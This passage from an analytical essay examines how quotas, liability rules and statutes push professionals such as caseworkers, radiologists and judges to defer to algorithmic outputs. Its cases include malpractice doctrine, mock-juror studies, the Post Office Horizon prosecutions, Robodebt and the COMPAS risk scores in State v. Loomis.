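Silence can also mean that staff have no way to object. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced a new watchlist system at the border, and officers could no longer get a team to correct wrong records on the spot. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the new system had no dedicated route for reporting such errors. In the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer make the corrections. The Home Office admitted that some staff may have left errors unreported because they didn't know how to report them. It introduced a temporary online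 form in October 2025, and by March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, which led to the removal of about 5,000 incorrect records. The number of complaints in the first year would therefore have made the watchlist seem far more accurate than it was.

### Making agreement cost as much as disagreement

The most direct remedy is to require caseworkers to give reasons whether they accept the score or override it. Dropping the requirement for overrides would also treat both decisions equally, but the vendor would lose what it learns from those reasons. Each reason has to mention something in the file, because otherwise "Agrees with score" would soon become the standard entry.

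Requiring a reason for every acceptance would be expensive. If writing a reason takes 4 minutes, an acceptance takes 14, and a caseworker can handle about 34 cases a day instead of 45. The county would then need 13 caseworkers instead of ten. It could instead require reasons for a random tenth of acceptances, chosen after the caseworker has decided so that she can't know in advance which ones she will have to explain. Even that would take 18 of her 30 spare minutes a day and leave her less time for overrides.

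A requirement to give reasons should therefore come with protected time. The county could count a file that she reads in full as two cases towards her quota, and an override as three. These take 20 and 30 minutes, so a day's quota would always fit into 450 minutes, however often she disagreed. Neither accepting nor overriding would give her an advantage. The office would clear fewer reports when staff found more mistakes, and the manager could tell from the backlog that he had too few people for the checking the software needed. Some staff might leave a file open and claim to have read it, which is another reason to reread a sample of their decisions.

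Such audits should cover accepted cases as well as overrides, and check the decision, not just the software. The Home Office says it tests IPIC's data and rules every year on a random sample. These tests could show that a rule works as intended, but not whether a caseworker should have accepted IPIC's recommendation for a particular person.

Audits also require records, and Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, point out that logs kept for accountability create privacy risks. IPIC, for example, keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data it used, and Privacy International objects even to keeping the recommendations. An auditor would struggle to tell whether an old recommendation was right when it was made. If the audit took place within weeks of the decision, the auditor could still check the facts, and the Home Office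 would have less reason to keep anything for five years.

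## How liability pushes professionals to follow the machine

Even with fair quotas and good audits, a family could still sue the caseworker. If the child came to harm after she overrode a high score, the family's lawyer could use that score against her in court, whereas if she had followed a low score, she could cite it in her defence. Legal scholars have studied this problem mainly for doctors, who face the same choice whenever software reads a scan.

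### How a new tool enters the standard of care

A claimant in a negligence case must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused an injury. A bad outcome is not enough, because patients sometimes die even when their doctors are competent. New technology can change what the standard of care requires.

In 1928 the tugboat T.J. Hooper sailed into an Atlantic storm without a working radio and missed the weather warnings. Coastal tugs did not generally carry radios, and courts sometimes accepted customary practice as a full defence. In 1932 the American appeal judge Learned Hand rejected that defence. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that the courts must decide what care requires. In *Carroll Towing* (1947) he reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less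 than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Cheap software could pass that test easily. Suppose an AI reading costs $5 a scan and catches one extra brain bleed in every 2,000 scans, and that a missed bleed causes $200,000 of harm. Each $5 prevents $100 of harm on average, so a hospital that refused to pay it would be hard to defend.

For a long time, American courts usually protected doctors who did what other doctors did, even if they were all behind the times. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how that protection weakened. By 2009, almost half of the states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did. The standard can also change quickly. In 1910, a court in Washington state held that failing to take an X-ray could not by itself decide a case, but by 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured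 eye could be enough to make out a claim.

The legal standard of care does not always move back when the evidence changes. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies cast doubt on this, but the malpractice verdicts continued. If courts made software part of the standard of care, doctors might likewise feel bound to keep using it after it stopped performing well.

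### From a better machine to fewer doctors

Froomkin and colleagues assume that software will one day diagnose some condition better than doctors do, for example by missing fewer tumours without raising more false alarms. They predict from this history that a hospital that didn't use the software would then fall below the standard of care. At first, doctors would use it as a second opinion, and a doctor and the machine together might do better than either alone. As long as the combination did better, the law would require both, and there would be little to worry about.

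Once the machine alone does as well as the doctor and machine together, a doctor who overrides it departs from the standard of care and takes what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". Insurers and hospitals discourage overrides. Because they are paying for both the doctor and the software, they also cut the number of doctors, and those who remain check more cases less carefully. Students choose other specialties, and eventually few people can tell when the machine is wrong.

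Lastly, medical software of this kind learns mostly from images that doctors have labelled. When a manufacturer brings out a sharper scanner, a radiologist can read the new images almost immediately, but the software needs new labelled examples, and by then there may be too few radiologists to supply them. The old software could label the new images only if many patients were scanned on both machines, which for CT means extra radiation. The problem gets worse if machines also choose the treatment. If the software always misreads a certain set of symptoms and every hospital treats patients accordingly, no hospital will produce the records that would point to a better diagnosis.

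Some of these steps have more support than others. The claim that the machine alone could overtake a person and machine working together fits the pooled experiments described earlier, in which accuracy fell when a person was added to an AI that was better than they were. The claim that specialists would disappear rested on early, mixed evidence. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, many students said that fear of AI put them off radiology. But in the 2017–18 application round for US hospital training posts, diagnostic radiology attracted its highest share of applicants since 2010. Froomkin and colleagues also accept that the data problem would shrink if software could learn from fewer examples.

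They agree that malpractice law would be working as intended by pushing hospitals towards the more accurate diagnosis for the current patient. They argue that the harm falls on later patients, who cannot sue for missing out on a diagnosis that nobody was left to discover.

### How sure a doctor must be to disagree

A simple formula describes the pressure on one doctor. Let *p* be the probability, in her own judgment, that the machine is wrong about this patient, and suppose that a wrong decision always causes harm. If she deviates from the machine's answer, harm follows when the machine was right, and a court then blames her with probability *b_d*. If she follows it, harm follows when the machine was wrong, and a court blames her with probability *b_f*. Her expected blame is:

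if she deviates: (1 − p) × b_d

if she follows: p × b_f

Deviating is the safer choice for her only when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which means:

p > b_d / (b_d + b_f)

If *b_d* is 75% and *b_f* is 30%, both invented values, the threshold is 0.75 / 1.05, so she must be over 71% sure that the machine is wrong before it is safe to say so. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her patient would want her to deviate once she was more than 50% sure. Between 50% and 71%, a doctor who thought only about lawsuits would give the patient an answer that she believed was probably wrong.

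She needs much stronger evidence to be 71% sure that the machine is wrong than to be 50% sure. If the machine is wrong on 5% of cases, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is right before she has looked at anything. To think it more likely wrong than right, she needs evidence that is over 19 times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. To be more than 71% sure that it is wrong, she needs evidence that is nearly 48 times as likely.

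The two mistakes often don't do equal harm, as the calculation assumes. Suppose the software flags a brain bleed. If the doctor wrongly dismisses the flag, the patient may die, but if she wrongly follows it, the patient has an unnecessary scan, which might do serious harm one time in ten. Multiplying *b_f* by a tenth raises the threshold to 96%. If the software instead calls the scan clear and she suspects a bleed, deviating means ordering the extra scan, so *b_d* is multiplied by a tenth and the threshold falls to 20%.

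Liability pushes professionals towards whichever answer is less likely to end in a serious injury, even when the machine gives the other one. A doctor who fears lawsuits will accept nearly every alarm but double-check many of the all-clears. Child protection probably works in a similar way, since a needless visit is distressing but rarely makes the news. Fear of blame would therefore push staff to follow high scores more than low ones.

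### What mock jurors decided

The formula's accuracy depends on its two probabilities of blame, which researchers cannot yet estimate from real cases. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each participant, all US adults, one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of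 the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analysed the answers of the remaining 1,356.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, ran the experiment again in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German ones. The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose that the patient received:

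| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, giving the dose the AI recommended added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points. Participants therefore gave more weight to following the AI than to following standard care. This counts against legal scholars' prediction that doctors would protect themselves by sticking to standard care whatever the AI advised.

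Tacconelli and colleagues present the 2023 US result as a replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order. But the AI's backing added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the new instruction to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit may have made the difference. Among the German adults, the AI's backing added 0.30 points to the rating for the standard dose and almost nothing to the rating for the nonstandard one.

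The same experiment included 248 German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than the public, but they too thought worse of a colleague who rejected standard advice from the AI (5.31) than of one who accepted it (6.03). They rated accepting nonstandard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. The pressure to agree with the machine therefore does not come only from American juries.

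These are ratings of reasonableness, and nearly all are above the midpoint of the scale. A study of radiologists by Michael Bernstein and colleagues measured something closer to a verdict. Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rates.

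In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, and fell to 50% when the AI had missed it too. The radiologist therefore lost almost 20 percentage points of support by contradicting a correct AI, but gained only about six by agreeing with a mistaken one.

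The 75% and 50% figures can't be used in the formula to find the threshold for dismissing a flag, because both come from missed bleeds. A radiologist deciding whether to dismiss a flag needs to compare the blame for a missed bleed with the blame for an unnecessary scan, and the study did not cover unnecessary scans. If jurors rarely punish radiologists for those, the true threshold is well above the 60% that the two figures would give.

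A follow-up by the same team suggests that jurors care about how the radiologist reached her view. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors who read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it. When she had read it both before and after the flag, 53% did, which is close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study.

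All these participants read a short scenario and decided alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, which could weaken or strengthen the AI's effect. The scenarios also take the patient's injury as given, but as Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's overall risk depends on how often patients are harmed as well as on how jurors judge the harm. So a doctor who is nearly certain that the machine is wrong still protects herself best by treating the patient correctly.

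### Whether a better record creates a duty to follow

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a machine's greater accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. She writes about English law, which protects professional disagreement more firmly than the American cases do. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. The court found no negligence, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted that practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. An English doctor who overrides a machine can therefore defend herself by showing that responsible colleagues would have done the same for good reasons.

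Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to use or rely on AI only if an institution has validated and endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge it. The doctor needs information about the tool before the hospital adopts it, and help interpreting individual results afterwards. In her view, negligence depends on what a person could reasonably have understood and acted on in the circumstances, which a tool's success rate cannot settle. Systematic harm to minority groups can also go unnoticed when the average is good. Her approach would move part of the burden of justification from doctors to those who design, approve and endorse the systems.

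The condition about validation is convincing, because a doctor cannot test a product on thousands of patients herself, and a vendor's accuracy figure may come from patients unlike hers. The demand for interpretable results is harder to defend as a general rule, because doctors act every day on laboratory results they could not explain in detail, trusting that somebody has checked the equipment. It makes more sense where the doctor has information the machine lacks, since she needs to know whether its answer already reflects that information.

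Endorsement might also increase the pressure to defer. Berz notes that English judges rely on clinical guidelines, such as those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service. A doctor who follows them has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and one who departs from them must explain why. If the institute endorsed a diagnostic tool and told doctors to act on its results, they would have to explain themselves only when they overrode it, as in the county office.

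Others expect liability to discourage deference. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now "the safest way to use AI is as a confirmatory tool", though she thinks jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice. In interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist said that a colleague who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Froomkin and colleagues agree that a doctor who accepted a plainly absurd diagnosis could be negligent, even where the machine had become the standard of care.

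The brain-bleed experiment gives this side some support, since half of the participants blamed a radiologist whose only mistake was one that the AI had made too. In the formula, tougher treatment of careless reliance raises *b_f*. If *b_f* rose from 30% to 75%, the threshold would fall from 71% to 50%, and the doctor's interest would match her patient's. But a patient has to prove that the doctor should have noticed the machine's mistake, and Froomkin and colleagues expect this to get much harder once the machine's answer is the standard. Plausible wrong answers are more dangerous than absurd ones, and nobody looks careless for accepting them.

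### Blame without control

Blaming people more for following the machine could also punish those who never had a real chance to disagree. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over what it did, and so protects the system and its makers.

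Froomkin and colleagues apply the idea to the radiologists who remain after a hospital has cut its staff. Suppose a radiologist used to read 50 scans a day and now checks the software's answers on 250. In an eight-hour day, her time per scan falls from nearly ten minutes to less than two. She will miss more of the software's subtler errors, but her legal duty for each scan is probably unchanged, and her name is on five times as many reports. The hospital's decision caused most of those misses, but a patient's lawyer will find the radiologist first.

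Pilots can face blame whether they override the autopilot or rely on it. According to an article on autopilot lawsuits that Froomkin and colleagues quote, courts may infer negligence when a pilot switches to manual control in a crisis. But in *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a court held that the people in charge of a plane on autopilot must still keep a constant lookout. Each rule is sensible, but together they make pilots responsible for monitoring the autopilot and expose them to legal risk if they correct it.

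Doctors seem to expect similar treatment. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm. Another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer. A patient may be able to sue the manufacturer for a defective product, but Froomkin and colleagues point out that an unexpected answer from software that learns from data is not necessarily a defect. The patient could also sue the hospital, which chose the software and set the number of scans. Claims against hospitals might do more than claims against radiologists to give overloaded staff the time they need.

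A radiologist who fears blame could order more tests instead of deferring to the machine. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both brain-bleed studies, says that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

### Changing the rule

One of several legal changes that Froomkin and colleagues considered would protect doctors who overrule the machine unless they were grossly negligent, but leave them liable for failing to overrule it when they should have. This would lower *b_d*, perhaps too far. If *b_d* fell to 10% while *b_f* stayed at 30%, the threshold would drop to 25%, and it would be safer for a doctor to override the machine even when she thought it was probably right. Froomkin and colleagues worry about this because a patient whose doctor overrode a correct diagnosis would be worse off than under the present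 law.

Froomkin and colleagues prefer a standard of care that requires both a machine and meaningful review by a doctor, even after the machine alone does better. A patient could no longer win simply by showing that the doctor had departed from the machine's answer, though the doctor would still have to show that her decision was sensible on the facts. Hospitals would have to keep employing diagnosticians, who would keep their skills and go on producing labelled data. They admit that "meaningful" is vague, which would leave courts to work out how much review is enough, and that paying for both doctor and machine could put care out of some patients' reach.

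The juror experiments suggest that redefining the standard of care would weaken the pressure to follow the machine less than supporters of the change hope. Mock jurors blamed the radiologist more when the machine had found a bleed she missed, even though nobody had told them that the machine was the standard of care. A correct flag makes the bleed look easy to see, and a new definition would not change that.

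Telling jurors how often the AI errs might reduce the pressure on radiologists to defer to it. In Bernstein's study, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the AI wrongly called a scan clear. Bernstein says that such figures also make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI. But less blame for following the AI makes deference safer, so error rates would encourage independent judgment only if they reduced the blame for overriding by a larger proportion.

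A better-supported remedy is for radiologists to read the scan before seeing the AI's answer, which is also the simplest way to counter habitual agreement. A radiologist who did this was blamed less for disagreeing with the AI, despite missing the bleed both before and after seeing its answer. A hospital that wants its radiologists to have this protection has to give them time for the first reading.

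## How statutes and courts give machine output legal force

In a negligence trial, a court decides after the event whether a professional should have followed the machine. Legislators, judges and agencies can also decide in advance how much weight a machine's output carries. A court can presume that a computer was working properly. An agency can demand repayment of a debt that its software calculated, and leave the citizen to disprove it. A statute can treat a program's decision as an official's, or make a risk score the starting point for a judge's decision. These arrangements save time mostly by shifting responsibility for finding the machine's mistakes to someone else.

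### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a document produced by a computer to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the courts have since 2000 applied a rebuttable presumption that a computer was working correctly. If someone rebuts the presumption, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it was working correctly.

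*The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) is one of several submissions to the ministry about this presumption. In an earlier article, Mason explains that section 69 had become hard to comply with as computer evidence became more common. The Law Commission foresaw the main objection to repeal, that a defendant who knows nothing about a machine can hardly produce evidence of a fault in it. It expected courts to ask for very little from such a defendant.

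The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, was among the bodies that had wanted section 69 repealed. From 1999 it installed Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster (the self-employed person who ran the branch) responsible for it. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon.

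Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. The Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £74,000, and she was tried in 2010. Her lawyers argued more than once that the trial was unfair because the Post Office had not disclosed enough about faults in Horizon, but the court let it go ahead. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money, and asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tested system in use at thousands of branches. They convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Weeks before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a bug that affected the accounts of dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence.

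Software that handles accounts correctly in thousands of branches can still be quite unreliable in the cases that reach court, because prosecutors see only the shortfalls. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit accounts every month, and the software reports a large false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If staff also commit 24 thefts of that size a year, a third of all large shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

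A subpostmaster could see that the balance was wrong, but not why, because Fujitsu held the error records. To get them, a defendant had to persuade the court that a fault was a real possibility, which was difficult without the records. Subpostmasters finally overcame this in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, which 555 of them brought jointly, with outside funding. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The Post Office had spent over £100 million trying to stop the group from proving this, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, and no single defendant could have matched that sum.

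The presumption was only one cause of the convictions, and perhaps not the main one. Misra's jury heard experts on both sides, and many other defendants pleaded guilty, sometimes to avoid prison. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, it blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew.

It is also unclear whether section 69 would have saved the subpostmasters convicted on Horizon's figures. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective could testify that a shop's tills were working properly without being a computer expert. A Post Office manager might have testified about Horizon in the same way. Courts also convicted subpostmasters on figures from Horizon's predecessor, Capture, which some branches used in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. The first of those cases was on its way to the Court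 of Appeal in March 2026.

### What the government has done since

In 2022 a justice minister said that the government had no plans to review the presumption, but in January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether it was still fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut. The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

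Some members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, but withdrew her amendment on 11 February after the minister hinted at another solution. By 10 March, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the next debate, the plan was to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts manage criminal cases. Baroness Kidron welcomed this but called it a "quick fix" that postponed dealing with the presumption itself. She also asked how a defendant could contest a glitch without access to the system that produced it, the same question the Law Commission raised in 1997.

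### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Unlike the Horizon prosecutions, which had to persuade a criminal court, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt put people in debt without going to court. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to compare the income people had reported to its benefits agency, Centrelink, with their tax records. Centrelink assessed income every fortnight, but the tax office generally had a single figure for the year. If the reported income didn't match the tax records, the software could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

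In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A student is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives A$6,500 from Centrelink. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, so the software treats A$400 of each payment as an overpayment and calculates a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

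Averaging can also miss real debts. If she had claimed all year and earned A$400 every second fortnight, she should have lost A$100 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,300 in total. Her average income would have been A$200 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the software would have found no overpayment. The method is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people claim benefits for part of a year because their income has just changed.

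Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch would often ask the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, Centrelink wrote to recipients instead, and they had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't answer or couldn't find the payslips, Centrelink based the debt on the averaged figure. This was much cheaper for the agency. The number of compliance letters rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week in 2016.

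The agency still bore the legal burden of proving that a debt existed, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not meet the law's requirements. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, found in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn of his reasoning, and the agency kept averaging.

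Deanna Amato's case ended the practice. The agency claimed that she owed about A$2,750 and took her tax refund of about A$1,700 as part payment. After she sued, it recalculated the debt from her actual pay and got A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not justify the debt.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was unlawful. The proposal to Cabinet had said no new legislation was needed, despite the lawyers' advice. The commission recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language when and how they used automation, publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek a review. The government accepted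 nearly all of the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in late 2024.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the rest, and add A$112 million in a class-action settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

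Robodebt also shows a limit of any rule that tests only whether a computer was working. The software divided by 26 correctly every time. The mistake was in the instruction, so an engineer could truthfully have certified that the system was operating as designed.

### A program's decision as an official's

Officials can normally exercise a legal power only if a statute gives it to them, so a program that cancels a benefit raises the question of who made the decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 settles this with a *deeming clause*, a provision that treats one thing as another for legal purposes. Section 6A lets the Secretary, the head of the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and each such decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

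A deeming clause can protect citizens, as a tax case shows. In December 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Pintarich, received a letter in the name of a senior tax official. According to the letter, a payment of about A$839,000, including interest, would settle his debt if he made it by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him that he owed more interest. An officer had entered details into a template system and never read the letter it produced. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges held that there had been no decision to forgive the interest, because a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion in his or her mind. No deeming clause covered the letter, so the tax office was not bound by it. If one had applied, Pintarich would have had a stronger case for holding the office to what the letter said.

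The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that requiring a human mind for a decision would not suit a government that increasingly works by computer. That seems right, because an agency could then escape responsibility by leaving humans out.

However, the clause also lets an agency remove the official who might have noticed a mistake. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system had wrongly cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require the decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling, but the program kept cancelling as before. The deeming clause did not make those cancellations lawful, and each person could have appealed, but only if they knew that the law required someone to consider their circumstances and that nobody had.

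Automating a decision also makes the reasons for it harder to obtain. A court can set aside an official's decision if she ignored something relevant, and her notes usually show what she considered. When a program decides, the court can examine only its inputs and rules. An official who later writes the reasons is reconstructing a decision she did not make.

Whether a wrong decision can be corrected depends on what else the statute provides. Australia's Migration Act has a similar deeming clause for certain computer decisions, but it also lets the minister replace a decision with a more favourable one if the program was not functioning correctly. That power might not help someone harmed by a program that correctly applied a bad rule, such as Robodebt's division by 26.

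### Kentucky's default and the judges who left it

Statutes do not always entrench deference. In 2011 Kentucky passed House Bill 463, which required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when deciding on release before trial, but it did not change their decisions permanently. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default became release without a cash payment. Judges could depart from this default if they gave a reason, and a few words were usually enough.

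Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the law took effect. Judges immediately began setting bail without cash much more often, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the next few years, judges drifted back towards their earlier habits, and much of the change disappeared. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose slightly, so the law did not achieve the hoped-for combination of more releases and less crime.

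Alex Albright studied the same reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the source of the earlier finding that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. She also found that judges in whiter counties changed their practice more, which widened the racial gap across the state. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for different regional trends. Their results may differ partly because the gap between counties is itself a regional difference, which researchers must either count as an effect of the law or remove.

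Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. It compares similar defendants, only some of whose scores came with a recommendation of leniency. In marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright argues that it protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a defendant they released committed a crime.

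This makes the drift back more puzzling. Judges' fear of blame probably outweighed the cover they had. A judge who releases a defendant can end up in the news if the defendant attacks someone, while nobody learns that a detained defendant would have behaved well. The Kentucky default was the riskier choice for judges, and they could easily give a reason to depart from it. In the invented county, the default for high scores is also the safer choice for the caseworker, so it seems much more likely to last.

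Stevenson's results show that Kentucky's judges soon returned to their own judgment, but don't establish that they were right to do so. Angelova and colleagues estimated that most judges in a city elsewhere in the United States did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Risk scores in sentencing

A statute can make a score the default, but courts may also have to decide whether to allow scores at all. The leading American case began in 2013, when police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

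Loomis appealed on three grounds. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. The score described how people like him behaved, although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. It also took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three arguments against the use of a risk score in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into his score, even if he could not see how the tool weighed them, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. But the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain the other factors that support the sentence. It also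 required reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The warnings are sensible, but I doubt they do much. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this defendant. The rule against letting the score decide the sentence is also nearly impossible to enforce. A judge who has seen "high risk" can list the offence and the criminal record as his reasons, and he may not know himself how much the score affected him.

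### Proposed Rule 707

American federal rule-makers have considered an approach opposite to the English presumption. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert witness's opinion must rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could avoid this test by offering a machine's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to such output.

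The committee published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Some argued that there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, particularly in criminal cases. The draft's main weakness was the term "machine-generated", which would literally include any computer printout, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, lawyers' groups also worried that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, and that only wealthy litigants could afford the experts.

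In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend adoption. It rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence, which it defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent fair notice.

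The narrower definition, which is limited to AI, avoids the printout problem but might exclude software like Horizon, the best-documented failure of computer evidence. An accounting program adds up transactions and reports a balance, which is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Courts still sent people to prison on the basis of Horizon's balances.

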